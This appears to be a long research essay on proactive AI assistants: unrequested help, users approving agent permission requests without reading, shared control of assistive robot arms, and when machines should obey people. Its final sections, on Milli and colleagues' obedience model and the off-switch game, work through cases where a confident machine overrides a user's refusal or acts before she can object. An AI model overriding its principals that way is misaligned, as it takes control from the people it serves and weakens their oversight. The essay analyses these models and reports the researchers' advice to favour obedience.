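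Mistakes can also spread from one action to the next. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that Horvitz's model was made for single decisions, while an agent's task may involve thirty steps that depend on one another. If each step independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all thirty are right is 21 percent.

*Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) makes the more basic objection that mixed-initiative methods decide how to act within a task whose possible goals and relevant facts the designer has already specified. A system can then be confident simply because it has never considered what matters. Ruth's agent may calculate carefully whether she wants to go to the party, when she really wants to take her father to lunch the week before. Asking "Shall I book the train?" would not reveal this, but "What would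 you like to do about your father's birthday?" might, although it takes longer to answer.

### When nobody asked for the help

The utilities in the example are invented. Experiments on unrequested help give some idea of what real utilities depend on, though two of these experiments seem at first to disagree.

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 571 full-time workers in the US imagine preparing a presentation with an AI add-on for PowerPoint. In one version, the worker asked it for help. In another, it popped up and offered to work on some ideas. In a third, it had already drafted a presentation without asking. Each participant read one version and then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

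The average threat score was 2.47 when the worker had asked for help, 2.93 when the add-on offered it and 2.84 when the add-on provided it without asking. Both kinds of unrequested help were significantly more threatening than requested help, but the difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.518). People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help. However, the version of the story accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in threat, and the workers were only imagining the situation.

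People also feel threatened by unrequested help from colleagues. In the first of Harari and Amir's two experiments, with 761 workers, the threat score rose from 2.37 for requested help to 2.70 for unrequested help when it came from ChatGPT, and from 1.83 to 2.83 when it came from a colleague. Workers found ChatGPT's help more threatening than a colleague's when they had asked for it, but about equally threatening when they hadn't.

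In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) found that people distinguish between levels of initiative, whereas the results above suggest that asking first makes little difference. In her field study, 305 people responded to 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted soft paternalism, roughly help that steers people but leaves the decision with them. They consistently resisted systems that acted entirely on their own, yet they did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy.

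The most likely explanation is that the studies measured different objections. Harari and Amir measured whether help makes people feel incompetent. An offer and a finished draft both imply that the worker could use some help, so it makes sense that they have about the same effect. Mihale-Wilson measured whether people accept a system making the decision, and an offer leaves the decision with them. The stakes may have mattered too. The worker in the PowerPoint story could ignore the unrequested draft, so it decided little for them and was closer to an offer than Ruth's ticket was.

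The two objections also affect Horvitz's thresholds differently. If unrequested help makes people feel incompetent, and this lowers the value of both asking and acting by 0.1, the threshold between asking and acting stays at 0.82, but the threshold between waiting and asking rises from 0.18 to 0.36. The risk of making people feel incompetent is therefore a reason to wait more often. A dislike of not being consulted lowers only the value of acting, so it is a reason to ask before acting, but always asking permission doesn't address the first objection.

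An assistant that waits to be asked can still weaken people's sense that their work is their own. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with an editor that suggested a sentence only when they clicked a button. With the suggestions, people's sense that the text was their own fell by about 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, although the work felt easier. Part of the drop may come from the type of document, because the email was always the one they wrote alone.

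### What an offer leaves for the person to do

An assistant can offer a finished answer or something to think about. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in story writing. They recruited 15 pairs of people, and in each pair one person wrote while the other secretly played the AI. The hidden partner watched the writer's face and screen, listened to them think aloud, and chose which suggestions to send, mostly from a list that a language model produced.

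Each writer outlined two stories in separate 45-minute sessions. In one session, the suggestions were next sentences that the writer could insert with a click. In the other, they were proposals, often phrased as questions about where the plot might go, which the writer could not paste into the story. Writers reported more autonomy and ownership with the proposals, but also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. One writer compared the proposals to a friend suggesting ideas and the next-sentence suggestions to "a very useful tool".

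Across sessions, writers who accepted more suggestions felt less autonomous. Yin and colleagues found exceptions among writers who wrote a lot of new material after a suggestion instead of just following it. The study had 15 writers and did not test this point experimentally, so it is hard to know whether the suggestions inspired these writers or whether they would have kept control of their writing anyway.

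For Ruth's birthday greeting, the equivalent of a proposal would be to ask, "Do you want to mention the summer he taught you to sail?" She would still have to write the message herself, so this kind of help would suit someone who wants the message to be her own better than someone who wants it finished.

### Choosing the moment

Waiting often means delaying an offer rather than dropping it, and the same offer can be more welcome at a better moment. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, with 15 professional programmers who used a proactive assistant in their ordinary work for five days in 2025. The assistant looked for ways to improve code quality and made 229 offers at three kinds of moment.

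| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Programmer opened the suggestion | Programmer dismissed the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After saving a finished piece of work to the project's history | 155 | 52% | Not reported here |
| After giving the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After rejecting an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Programmers who had just finished something were ready to review it. Those who had just rejected an edit usually already knew what they wanted, and one said the new offer felt "like advertisement". A rejected edit was therefore mostly a reason to leave the programmer alone here, even though it looks like evidence that they need more help.

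The offers differed in content as well as timing, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Participants who opened a suggestion also didn't necessarily find it useful, and only 27 percent of all participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

Programmers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. But they measured the time until someone accepted or copied the code, so the programmers may just have checked it less carefully.

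An earlier version of the assistant opened its chat window without asking. Seven programmers who tried it found this intrusive and preferred a small pop-up that let them decide whether to open the chat. The difference between offering and acting therefore mattered to people whose screens the assistant took over, even though an offer and a finished draft were about equally threatening in Harari and Amir's imagined office scenario.

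The hidden partners in the story-writing study worked out their own rules for when to make suggestions. They watched for frowns and long pauses as signs that the writer was stuck, and some sent fewer suggestions after several rejections. Writers typed about 1.2 times as fast after a suggestion as they did on average. They might have sped up anyway, because people who pause usually start again, and the study had no sessions without suggestions for comparison. One writer complained that many of the plot ideas arrived too late to revise the story to fit them.

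A system can also withhold suggestions that the user is likely to reject. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) proposes this for coding assistants, citing a study in which programmers rejected about 70 percent of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. Ellis and colleagues' results also support showing fewer suggestions, since most programmers preferred the team's assistant even though it made over a third fewer than its rival. But a system that learns only from acceptance will learn what people like to click on, and could hide a warning about a security flaw that may be unwelcome but worth showing.

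### Approving without reading

Horvitz's formula assumes that users think about a question before answering it. This matters for Ruth's agent because the approval step that Meta and OpenAI put before a purchase would protect her only if she read what she was approving.

Programmers already answer many such requests, because their agents ask before changing files or running commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit this.

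One interviewee complained that answering every request cancels out the time the agent saves, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another read the requests and found it exhausting. People were selective, though, and over three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 percent approval rate for permission requests among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is weaker evidence of inattention than it seems, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93 percent of requests if that share were harmless. To test whether users are paying attention, researchers need to include requests that users should refuse.

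Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did this with 113 people who had no background in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

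| How the group made decisions | Requests per person | Time spent per person | Excessive actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 40% |
| A model referred some actions | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 60% |

Participants who decided on every action themselves spent about eight seconds on each and still approved two-fifths of the excessive ones. In the group with the automatic reviewer, the model correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the person, who approved nearly half of them, so better detection would not have helped. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported feeling highly in control.

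Inattention is only part of the explanation. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but many people might welcome such a call. The money and messages were also imaginary. Still, the experiment shows that people often approve an action outside the task, even when the request for approval is in plain language and is one of only 18 they have to deal with.

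Reading a request carefully doesn't help if the request leaves out the consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of them, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A collection of reports can't show how often approval fails.

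### Asking less often

Many current products make users choose between answering too many questions and having too little control. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to answering requests was automatic review by a language model, and users might have little or no say in that review. Researchers have suggested several ways to avoid this choice.

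An agent can group its questions. Zhou and colleagues modeled when an agent should stop for a check during a long task, weighing the time a check takes against the time the person would spend finding a mistake later and waiting for the agent to redo the work. In one example with five steps, the first two steps each have a 70 percent chance of being right and the others have 85 or 90 percent. Once the person has checked the first step, the best plan is to check again after the second and third and then only at the end, so the agent asks more often where it is more likely to go wrong.

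In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, 81 percent preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and participants finished 13.54 percent sooner with them. The test compared them with too few questions rather than too many, so it doesn't directly show that grouping questions prevents careless approval. The method also assumes that results are clearly right or wrong and that the agent can redo a bad step. It would suit an agent that edits forty photographs, but it wouldn't help Ruth if the agent bought the ticket at step three and checked with her at step five.

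Making actions reversible removes the need for some questions. Suppose the train company gives full refunds, so that an unwanted ticket is worth 0.6 to Ruth instead of 0. With the other utilities unchanged, the probability at which the agent may buy without asking falls from 0.82 to 0.40. Yan suggests letting the user cancel a reversible action during a short countdown beforehand and undo it with a button afterwards, but did not test either. Both depend on Ruth noticing the action in time, and neither can reverse the effect of an email her brother has already read. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether an action can be undone, which would at least help people decide which requests to read carefully.

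Standing limits should work too if they are firm, because a "never" rule doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But the group that set its own rules in Yan's experiment let through more excessive actions than any other group, because its members seldom set firm limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and only 15 went ahead under "allow" rules.

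It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already taken care of the matter. For private information, "never" would have stopped every excessive action without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known this in advance, and in the other categories a blanket "never" would have blocked useful actions too. Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Ruth might hesitate to forbid all spending but happily forbid any non-refundable purchase over £30.

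Yan proposes that an agent could help write such rules. For instance, after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the agent could suggest allowing messages to that person from then on. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Yan's proposal has the user confirm the new rule first. This is a reasonable safeguard if she reads that request more carefully than she read the earlier ones.

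## Deciding how much control to take

Ruth's agent either buys the ticket or doesn't. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the computer can take any degree of control by combining the joystick's commands with its own plan. Roboticists call this shared control, meaning that a person and a machine jointly steer one device. The machine's share is a number, so researchers can change it and see how people react.

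### Blending two commands

The usual rule adds the two commands together:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

Each command has a direction and a speed. The arm follows only the joystick at α = 0 and only the computer at α = 1. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) still describes this kind of blending as a common approach.

Suppose the man with weak hands pushes the joystick forward while the computer commands the arm to move left at the same speed. If α is 0.25, the arm moves three parts forward for every part left, which is 18 degrees away from the direction he asked for. In general, the tangent of this angle is α / (1 − α).

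Suppose he pushes right while the computer still commands a move to the left. The two commands partly cancel, and the arm moves at 1 − 2α times the speed he asked for. When α is above 0.5, that number is negative, so the arm moves left.

| α | Commands at right angles: how far the arm turns away from his command | Opposed commands: what the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18° | Moves his way at half speed |
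| 0.5 | 45° | Stops |
| 0.75 | 72° | Moves against him at half speed |
| 0.8 | 76° | Moves against him at 60% of full speed |

Some designers use 0.8, the value in the last row, as a safety limit. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps α there so that the person always keeps some control. But at that cap, the person can't stop the arm if the computer's command is equally strong. The cap would have to be 0.5 to guarantee that the person could stop it. Letting go of the joystick wouldn't stop the arm either, because this system then hands control to the robot.

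Averaging can also produce a movement that neither side would have chosen. If there is a vase in the way and the man steers left around it while the computer steers right, an equal blend sends the arm straight into the vase. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues warn about this kind of failure in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). It happens because the rule doesn't check the combined command before the arm carries it out.

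### Why confident mistakes are the hardest to resist

Many systems raise α as the computer becomes more confident about the person's goal. This seems sensible, since a computer that is only guessing should not take much control. But it also leaves the person with the least power to correct the mistakes the computer is most confident about.

In the earlier example, three small movements to the left raised the probability that the man wanted the cup to 96 percent. Suppose α equals that probability. The man now pushes right because he wants the phone, and each push cancels the evidence from one earlier movement. After the first push α is still 0.90, so the arm keeps moving left at 80 percent of full speed. After the second it moves left at half speed, and after the third it stops. Over those three pushes, the arm has moved more than one full step to the left. If the probability had started at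 only 75 percent, a single push would have stopped the arm.

Other ways of measuring confidence can make this worse. The blending system that Javdani and colleagues used for comparison based its confidence on how close the hand was to the nearest object. If α equalled that confidence and had passed 0.5, the arm would keep approaching the cup despite the man's pushes to the right, and the confidence would rise as it got closer.

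A similar loop can arise in the prediction. Some methods infer the goal from where the arm started and where it is now, ignoring the joystick commands in between. If the computer has moved the arm towards the cup, such a method treats that movement as evidence that the man wants the cup. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by predicting the goal only from the user's joystick commands.

### Helping before the goal is clear

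Blending has the opposite problem when the system's confidence is low, because the person gets little help. In an experiment where people used a robot arm to spear food with a fork, the blending system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence level required to assist. It assisted only 31 percent of the time.

Javdani and colleagues' alternative doesn't wait for a single likely goal. For each possible goal, the computer calculates how much effort would remain after each movement it could make. It then averages these costs, giving more weight to the likelier goals, and picks the movement with the lowest average:

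cost of movement a = Σ P(g) × (cost of a if the goal is g)

Suppose the cup is 40 centimetres ahead of the hand and 30 to the left, and the phone is 40 ahead and 30 to the right. Each is 50 centimetres away. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead leaves about 42 centimetres to either object. Moving 10 centimetres directly towards the cup leaves 40 centimetres to the cup but 48 to the phone, or 44 on average if both are equally likely. Moving ahead is therefore better while the goal is uncertain. If these are the only two options, the computer should turn towards the cup once the probability that the person wants it passes about 70 percent. If the hand is directly between the objects, no movement brings it closer to both, and the computer has to wait for the person.

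This method is called hindsight optimisation because it calculates as if the true goal will become known right after the next movement. A computer using it therefore never makes a movement just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable with a joystick, since the person reveals more about their goal with every push. The arm also carries out the person's full command and adds the computer's movement to it, instead of reducing the person's share of control as α grows.

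In their first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joystick less with hindsight optimisation than with blending, but they felt significantly less in control. One participant admitted to getting faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." The group also tended to prefer blending, although with so few people that could be chance.

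The recordings suggest a reason. People who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and corrected it now and then. Those who preferred blending often pushed against it. One participant's joystick commands would sometimes have opposed the assistance even if the computer had known the right object from the start, so the robot could go for the right object and still move in a way this person didn't want.

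The food experiment was harder because people had to position the fork using a joystick that controlled only two kinds of movement at a time. The researchers analysed data from 22 people, who tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full automation. The more the robot did, the less in control people felt. They still ranked hindsight optimisation above blending, and were faster and succeeded more often with it. However, they did not rate it significantly higher than blending on whether the robot had done what they wanted.

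Timing seems to explain much of the preference. Turning the fork downwards was the hardest part and came at the start, before the blending system was confident enough to help. By the time it did help, people could manage on their own. Hindsight optimisation turned the fork straight away, since every piece of food required it. Near the end of the task, however, if the camera had located the food slightly wrongly, hindsight optimisation kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

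### How control feels at five levels of assistance

These experiments changed several things at once, including when the help arrived and how it worked. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) kept the blending rule fixed and varied α. Their 24 participants steered a robot arm towards a small can with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. After each level, participants rated four statements about control, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

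Participants' sense of agency fell on all four statements as α rose. Most of the drop came in the middle of the range, with little difference among very low or very high values. People felt less in control even though the computer already had the can's position and could not steer the robot toward the wrong object.

More assistance also made the arm's path shorter. Across all trials, longer paths went with a higher sense of agency (r = 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Raising α both shortened the path and weakened the sense of agency, which could produce this correlation even if path length itself had no effect on how much in control people felt. In some trials with a high α, the path was nearly direct and the sense of agency was still above the neutral point, so people did not always have to give up one for the other.

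Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could estimate part of this feeling while it works by measuring the disagreement angle, the angle between the movement the user commands and the movement the arm makes. The 18, 45 and 72 degrees in the blending example are disagreement angles. A well-known theory holds that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. Consistent with this theory, larger angles went with lower ratings.

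However, the angle can be small when a person has little power. At α = 1 in this experiment, the joystick still controlled the arm's speed, but the computer alone chose its direction. Someone who happened to push towards the can would see no disagreement. A designer could use the measure to detect when a person is losing the feeling of control, but not to detect a loss of control that the person hasn't yet had a reason to notice.

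In the second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial while picking up a water bottle and a golf ball on a tee, in a total of 192 trials. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 percent of trials, around 1 in 20.3 percent and exactly 0 in 4.7 percent. In two-thirds of trials, participants didn't touch the dial after starting, and only 15.6 percent of trials included a change large enough for people to notice.

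The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, so the result may not mean that people like an even split. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced the result, and they suspect that using the dial while steering was too much effort. The extremes may be more informative, since people had to turn the dial to reach them. Participants chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, although the first part of the study had shown that it weakened their sense of agency.

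The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and were not recruited as users of assistive robots. Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience control differently. Somebody who needs a robot arm for every meal may not enjoy the challenge of steering it the way a volunteer might during an hour-long session.

### What people with disabilities prefer

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) followed ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm once a week for three weeks. One group clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. The other group steered the gripper themselves. Automation required far fewer commands, but by the end the manual group fetched objects from a counter-height shelf about as fast, according to *Clinical Activities*, from UCF's Assistive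 Robotics Lab. The automated arm remained faster for objects near the floor.

Satisfaction averaged 2.00 in the automated group and 2.19 in the manual group, on a scale from −3 to 3. Kim and colleagues say users thought the manual mode was better, but these figures are not enough to show this. Only ten people took part, each used only one mode, and both groups were very satisfied. The automated group also scored slightly higher on self-esteem. A safer conclusion is that saving people a lot of effort did not make them noticeably happier with the robot.

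The groups differed more in how they reacted to poor results. In the automated group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (r = −0.90), while in the manual group the relationship was weak (r = −0.30). People seemed to tolerate poor results more readily when they had caused them themselves than when the machine had.

Disabled people in other studies also wanted to stay involved. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) studied robot-assisted feeding with people who have mobility impairments. According to Collier and colleagues' summary, participants tended to prefer the options that took more effort but left them more control. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, people liked having an arm that could move by itself as a backup for days when they were unwell or got stuck, but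 they didn't want it to move by itself all the time.

Letting people adjust the assistance is one way to respect such differences. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tune how a robot arm shared control with them. All of them found a setting they accepted. Collier and colleagues point out that the participants had tried the best-performing setting but did not choose it.

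### Who gives the robot its instructions

A person can also have control over a robot without steering it. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine four household robots and rate how much control they would feel over each, on a scale from 1 to 5. From the answers, the researchers built a statistical model that gives these average ratings:

| Robot | Sense of agency |
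|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after the user has taught it the task | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself on the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Having a stranger control the robot lowered the sense of agency more than having the robot act by itself. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. This may well be right, but the robots also differed in other ways. According to the descriptions, the user could take over the taught robot with a controller, while the manufacturer's robot could start chores without a command if it "perceives the need". The higher rating for the taught robot may therefore reflect the chance to step in or the absence of unrequested help, as well as the teaching.

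Preferences also depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the mail, people mostly wanted one of the robots that act by themselves. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's robot last. The participants were young, mostly female, and only read descriptions, so the study provides little evidence of how they would feel after a month of steering a robot.

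### When assistance makes people feel more in control

In some experiments, help from a computer has strengthened people's sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor in the middle of a moving bar. The computer reduced the cursor's distance from the middle by a set percentage. People felt more in control with 33 percent assistance than with none. Their ratings at 66, 80, 85 and 90 percent did not differ significantly from those without help, and fell below that level only at 95 and 100 percent.

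So people could do very little of the work and feel as much in control as if they had done all of it. Ueda and colleagues hadn't told participants about the assistance, and hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so that its movements wouldn't reveal the computer's help. At 90 percent assistance, participants may have believed that they were good at the task.

But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Ueda and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people steered a dot towards a square while a computer kept it from moving away. The help also increased their sense of agency, and a later study found the same effect when people knew about it. But in a flight simulator experiment that Ueda and colleagues also describe, people felt less in control with each step the computer took over, from choosing a new heading to carrying it out.

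People can feel more in control even when their actions have no effect. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key, but told them that in most trials it would stop on its own, whatever they did. Participants still felt more responsible for stopping the circle if it briefly flashed when they pressed the key. A company could use the same trick to make customers feel in control of an assistant without giving them more control.

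### When people hand over decisions willingly

People sometimes knowingly give up control. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2014) studied people working alongside robots on a manufacturing task in which someone had to decide who would do which job and when. According to Javdani and colleagues' summary of the results, people were willing to leave these decisions to the robot if the team then worked together more smoothly. The researchers had expected workers to be happiest with part of that authority. A later experiment by Gombolay's group found that people were less aware of what was going on when the machine assigned the work.

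In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy people worked in pairs to have robots serve food and drinks in a simulated kitchen. They gave commands with their eyes and with brain signals. When the computer used the brain signals to choose between two options, it was right only 59 percent of the time. With the least automation, only two of the 15 pairs finished the task. When the robots drove themselves to places the users selected, 12 pairs finished. With full automation, ten pairs finished, taking about a third as long, and most people preferred this level. Participants' sense of agency differed only slightly between the levels.

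These results conflict less than they seem to with the studies in which people wanted more control, because a lower sense of agency doesn't always mean that people dislike the help. The people spearing food felt less in control with hindsight optimisation than with blending, but they still ranked hindsight optimisation higher.

How much control the system should take probably depends largely on how difficult the task is. People tended to prefer the less assertive system when picking up a cup and the more assertive one when positioning a fork. The two experiments used different robots and different groups of people, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but the kitchen experiment fits the same pattern. Steering a robot with unreliable brain signals is very unpleasant, so people lose little by giving up that kind of control.

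It also matters whether the help visibly changes what the person is doing. In the cursor task, the computer moved the cursor towards the spot people were already trying to reach, so most of the assistance looked like their own success. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, the arm visibly turned away from the direction of the joystick. On closer analysis of their data, Ueda and colleagues found that people felt less in control the further the cursor was from where their own movements would have put it. This agrees with Collier and colleagues' finding about the disagreement angle, although one experiment is usually cited for assistance and the other against it.

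People seem readier to give up the work than the choice of goal, which matters most for an assistant that predicts what they want. In the kitchen, users of the fully automated robots still chose their food and drink. In the food experiment, the fully automated arm picked the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Gombolay's workers did give up real decisions, but only about how to divide a job that everyone was trying to finish. No experiment has varied all of these conditions together, so their relative importance is unclear. For the feeding robot, at least, the results favour turning the fork early and letting the person eating choose the bite.

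## Responding when the person's command contradicts the prediction

Suppose Ruth's agent proposes the Friday train and she answers, "No, leave it." Last year she skipped a family wedding and later messaged a friend that she wished she had gone. The agent has read that message and predicts that she will regret missing the party too. It can follow her instruction, or book the train anyway because it estimates that she wants to go.

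Most people would want the agent to obey the command, but there is a serious argument for disobeying it. That argument shows what the agent would have to know before it could safely overrule someone.

### The argument for disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, begin with a self-driving car. It should give up the wheel when its owner thinks it is going too fast for the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident. Their general argument has four premises:

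1. The person and the machine have the same aim, which is that things go well for the person.
2. The person knows what she values, and the machine doesn't.
3. Her orders tell the machine something about what she values.
4. She sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve her own values.

A machine that always follows a person's latest order can't do better than she does, but one that learns from all her orders can sometimes detect a mistake. If Ruth has chosen the direct train nineteen times and then, late at night, picks one with three changes, she has probably tapped the wrong line.

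Milli and colleagues call the expected gain from acting on the estimate the autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[R(machine's action) − R(person's order)]

The machine's gain over an obedient one is how much better its action is for the person than the one she ordered, averaged over what might be true. When the machine obeys, the difference is zero, so any gain has to come from orders it disobeys. The paper proves that a machine with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless she always gives the best order. In the long run, such a machine follows her orders only when they are the best ones. It eventually gains more from people who make more mistakes, although it learns from them more slowly.

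The proof is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an assumption. The assumption that people make mistakes is obviously true. But a commercial assistant may not have the same aim as its user, since its maker may earn money from purchases or attention. Ruth may also not know yet what she wants, which would leave the assistant with no settled preference to estimate. And R usually leaves out how much she values being consulted. The proof depends most on the machine having a correct model of the person.

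### When the model of the person is wrong

In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave a machine the wrong list of things the person cared about. When the list was too long, the machine obeyed more often than it would have with the right list, and it still did better than a machine that always obeyed. When the list was too short, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than the machine that always obeyed.

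Suppose Ruth has a bad knee and prefers the 17:40 train because it is direct. She orders a ticket for it, although the 18:05 is faster and cheaper. An agent whose model includes only price and journey time treats her order as a mistake and books the 18:05. The agent could have learned from her order that she cares about the number of changes if its model had included them. When a model omits something a person cares about, the agent can mistake sensible orders for errors, much as a system that infers goals can go wrong when the person's actual goal isn't among those it considers.

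The way the machine learns also affects how often it obeys the person. It can look for the values that make her orders most probable, called a maximum likelihood estimate, or it can weigh her orders against its prior beliefs about her. With a maximum likelihood estimate, the machine in Milli and colleagues' model acts the same way however error-prone it assumes she is. A machine that uses prior beliefs gives her orders too little weight if it wrongly assumes she is careless.

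Milli and colleagues propose a test in which the machine obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen to carry it out after learning from that order alone. With a good model of what the person wants, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should keep obeying. In simulations, this precaution helped when the model was missing something and did little harm when it wasn't. They conclude that machines might one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

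### The off-switch game

A machine can also override someone by acting before they can object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine whose objective is to benefit a person but which is uncertain whether a particular act would do so. The machine can act at once without asking, propose the act and wait for an answer, or switch itself off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of acting at once is:

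0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If the machine waits and the person always judges correctly, the good act goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Now suppose the person errs with probability ε, either refusing a good act or approving a bad one. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20 = 8 − 12ε

This is more than 4 as long as ε is below one third. A machine that is 80 percent sure should therefore leave the decision even to someone who gets three in ten such decisions wrong. As the machine becomes surer, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

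| Machine's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate above which the machine overrides the person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | just under 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

A machine that is 99 percent confident overrides a person who errs only 2 percent of the time. If the true probability is 80 percent, acting is worth 4, while waiting for the person would have been worth 7.76.

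The same thresholds apply if the person has already said no. With these stakes, acting is worthwhile when the act is more than two-thirds likely to be good. If the machine's estimate is 80 percent and the person errs 10 percent of the time, a refusal lowers the estimate to 31 percent, so the machine stops. If the estimate starts at 99 percent and the person errs 2 percent of the time, a refusal lowers it to 66.9 percent, which is still just above the threshold, so the machine overrides the person even after taking the refusal into account.

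Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine "will be difficult to correct". But a machine made as unsure as possible would be of little use, so designers need a machine's confidence to be accurate. The calibration studies suggest that this is hard to achieve.

The example simplifies how people make mistakes, because in the paper's own model they err less when more is at stake. Someone who mistakenly refuses the +10 act 12 percent of the time would mistakenly approve the −20 act only about 2 percent of the time, which makes waiting more attractive. But some people shouldn't have the switch. The paper's example is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines how a machine should respond to shutdown requests only for specified circumstances.

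### Mishearing, faulty code and private knowledge

To use these thresholds, a machine needs an estimate of how often the person errs. It usually gets this from the same behaviour that it uses to infer her wishes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't reveal both, so the designer has to make assumptions about what a good decision looks like. If Ruth turns down three family visits, she may not want to go, or she may want to go and keep making decisions she regrets. An agent that assumes the second will discount the refusals that should correct its prediction.

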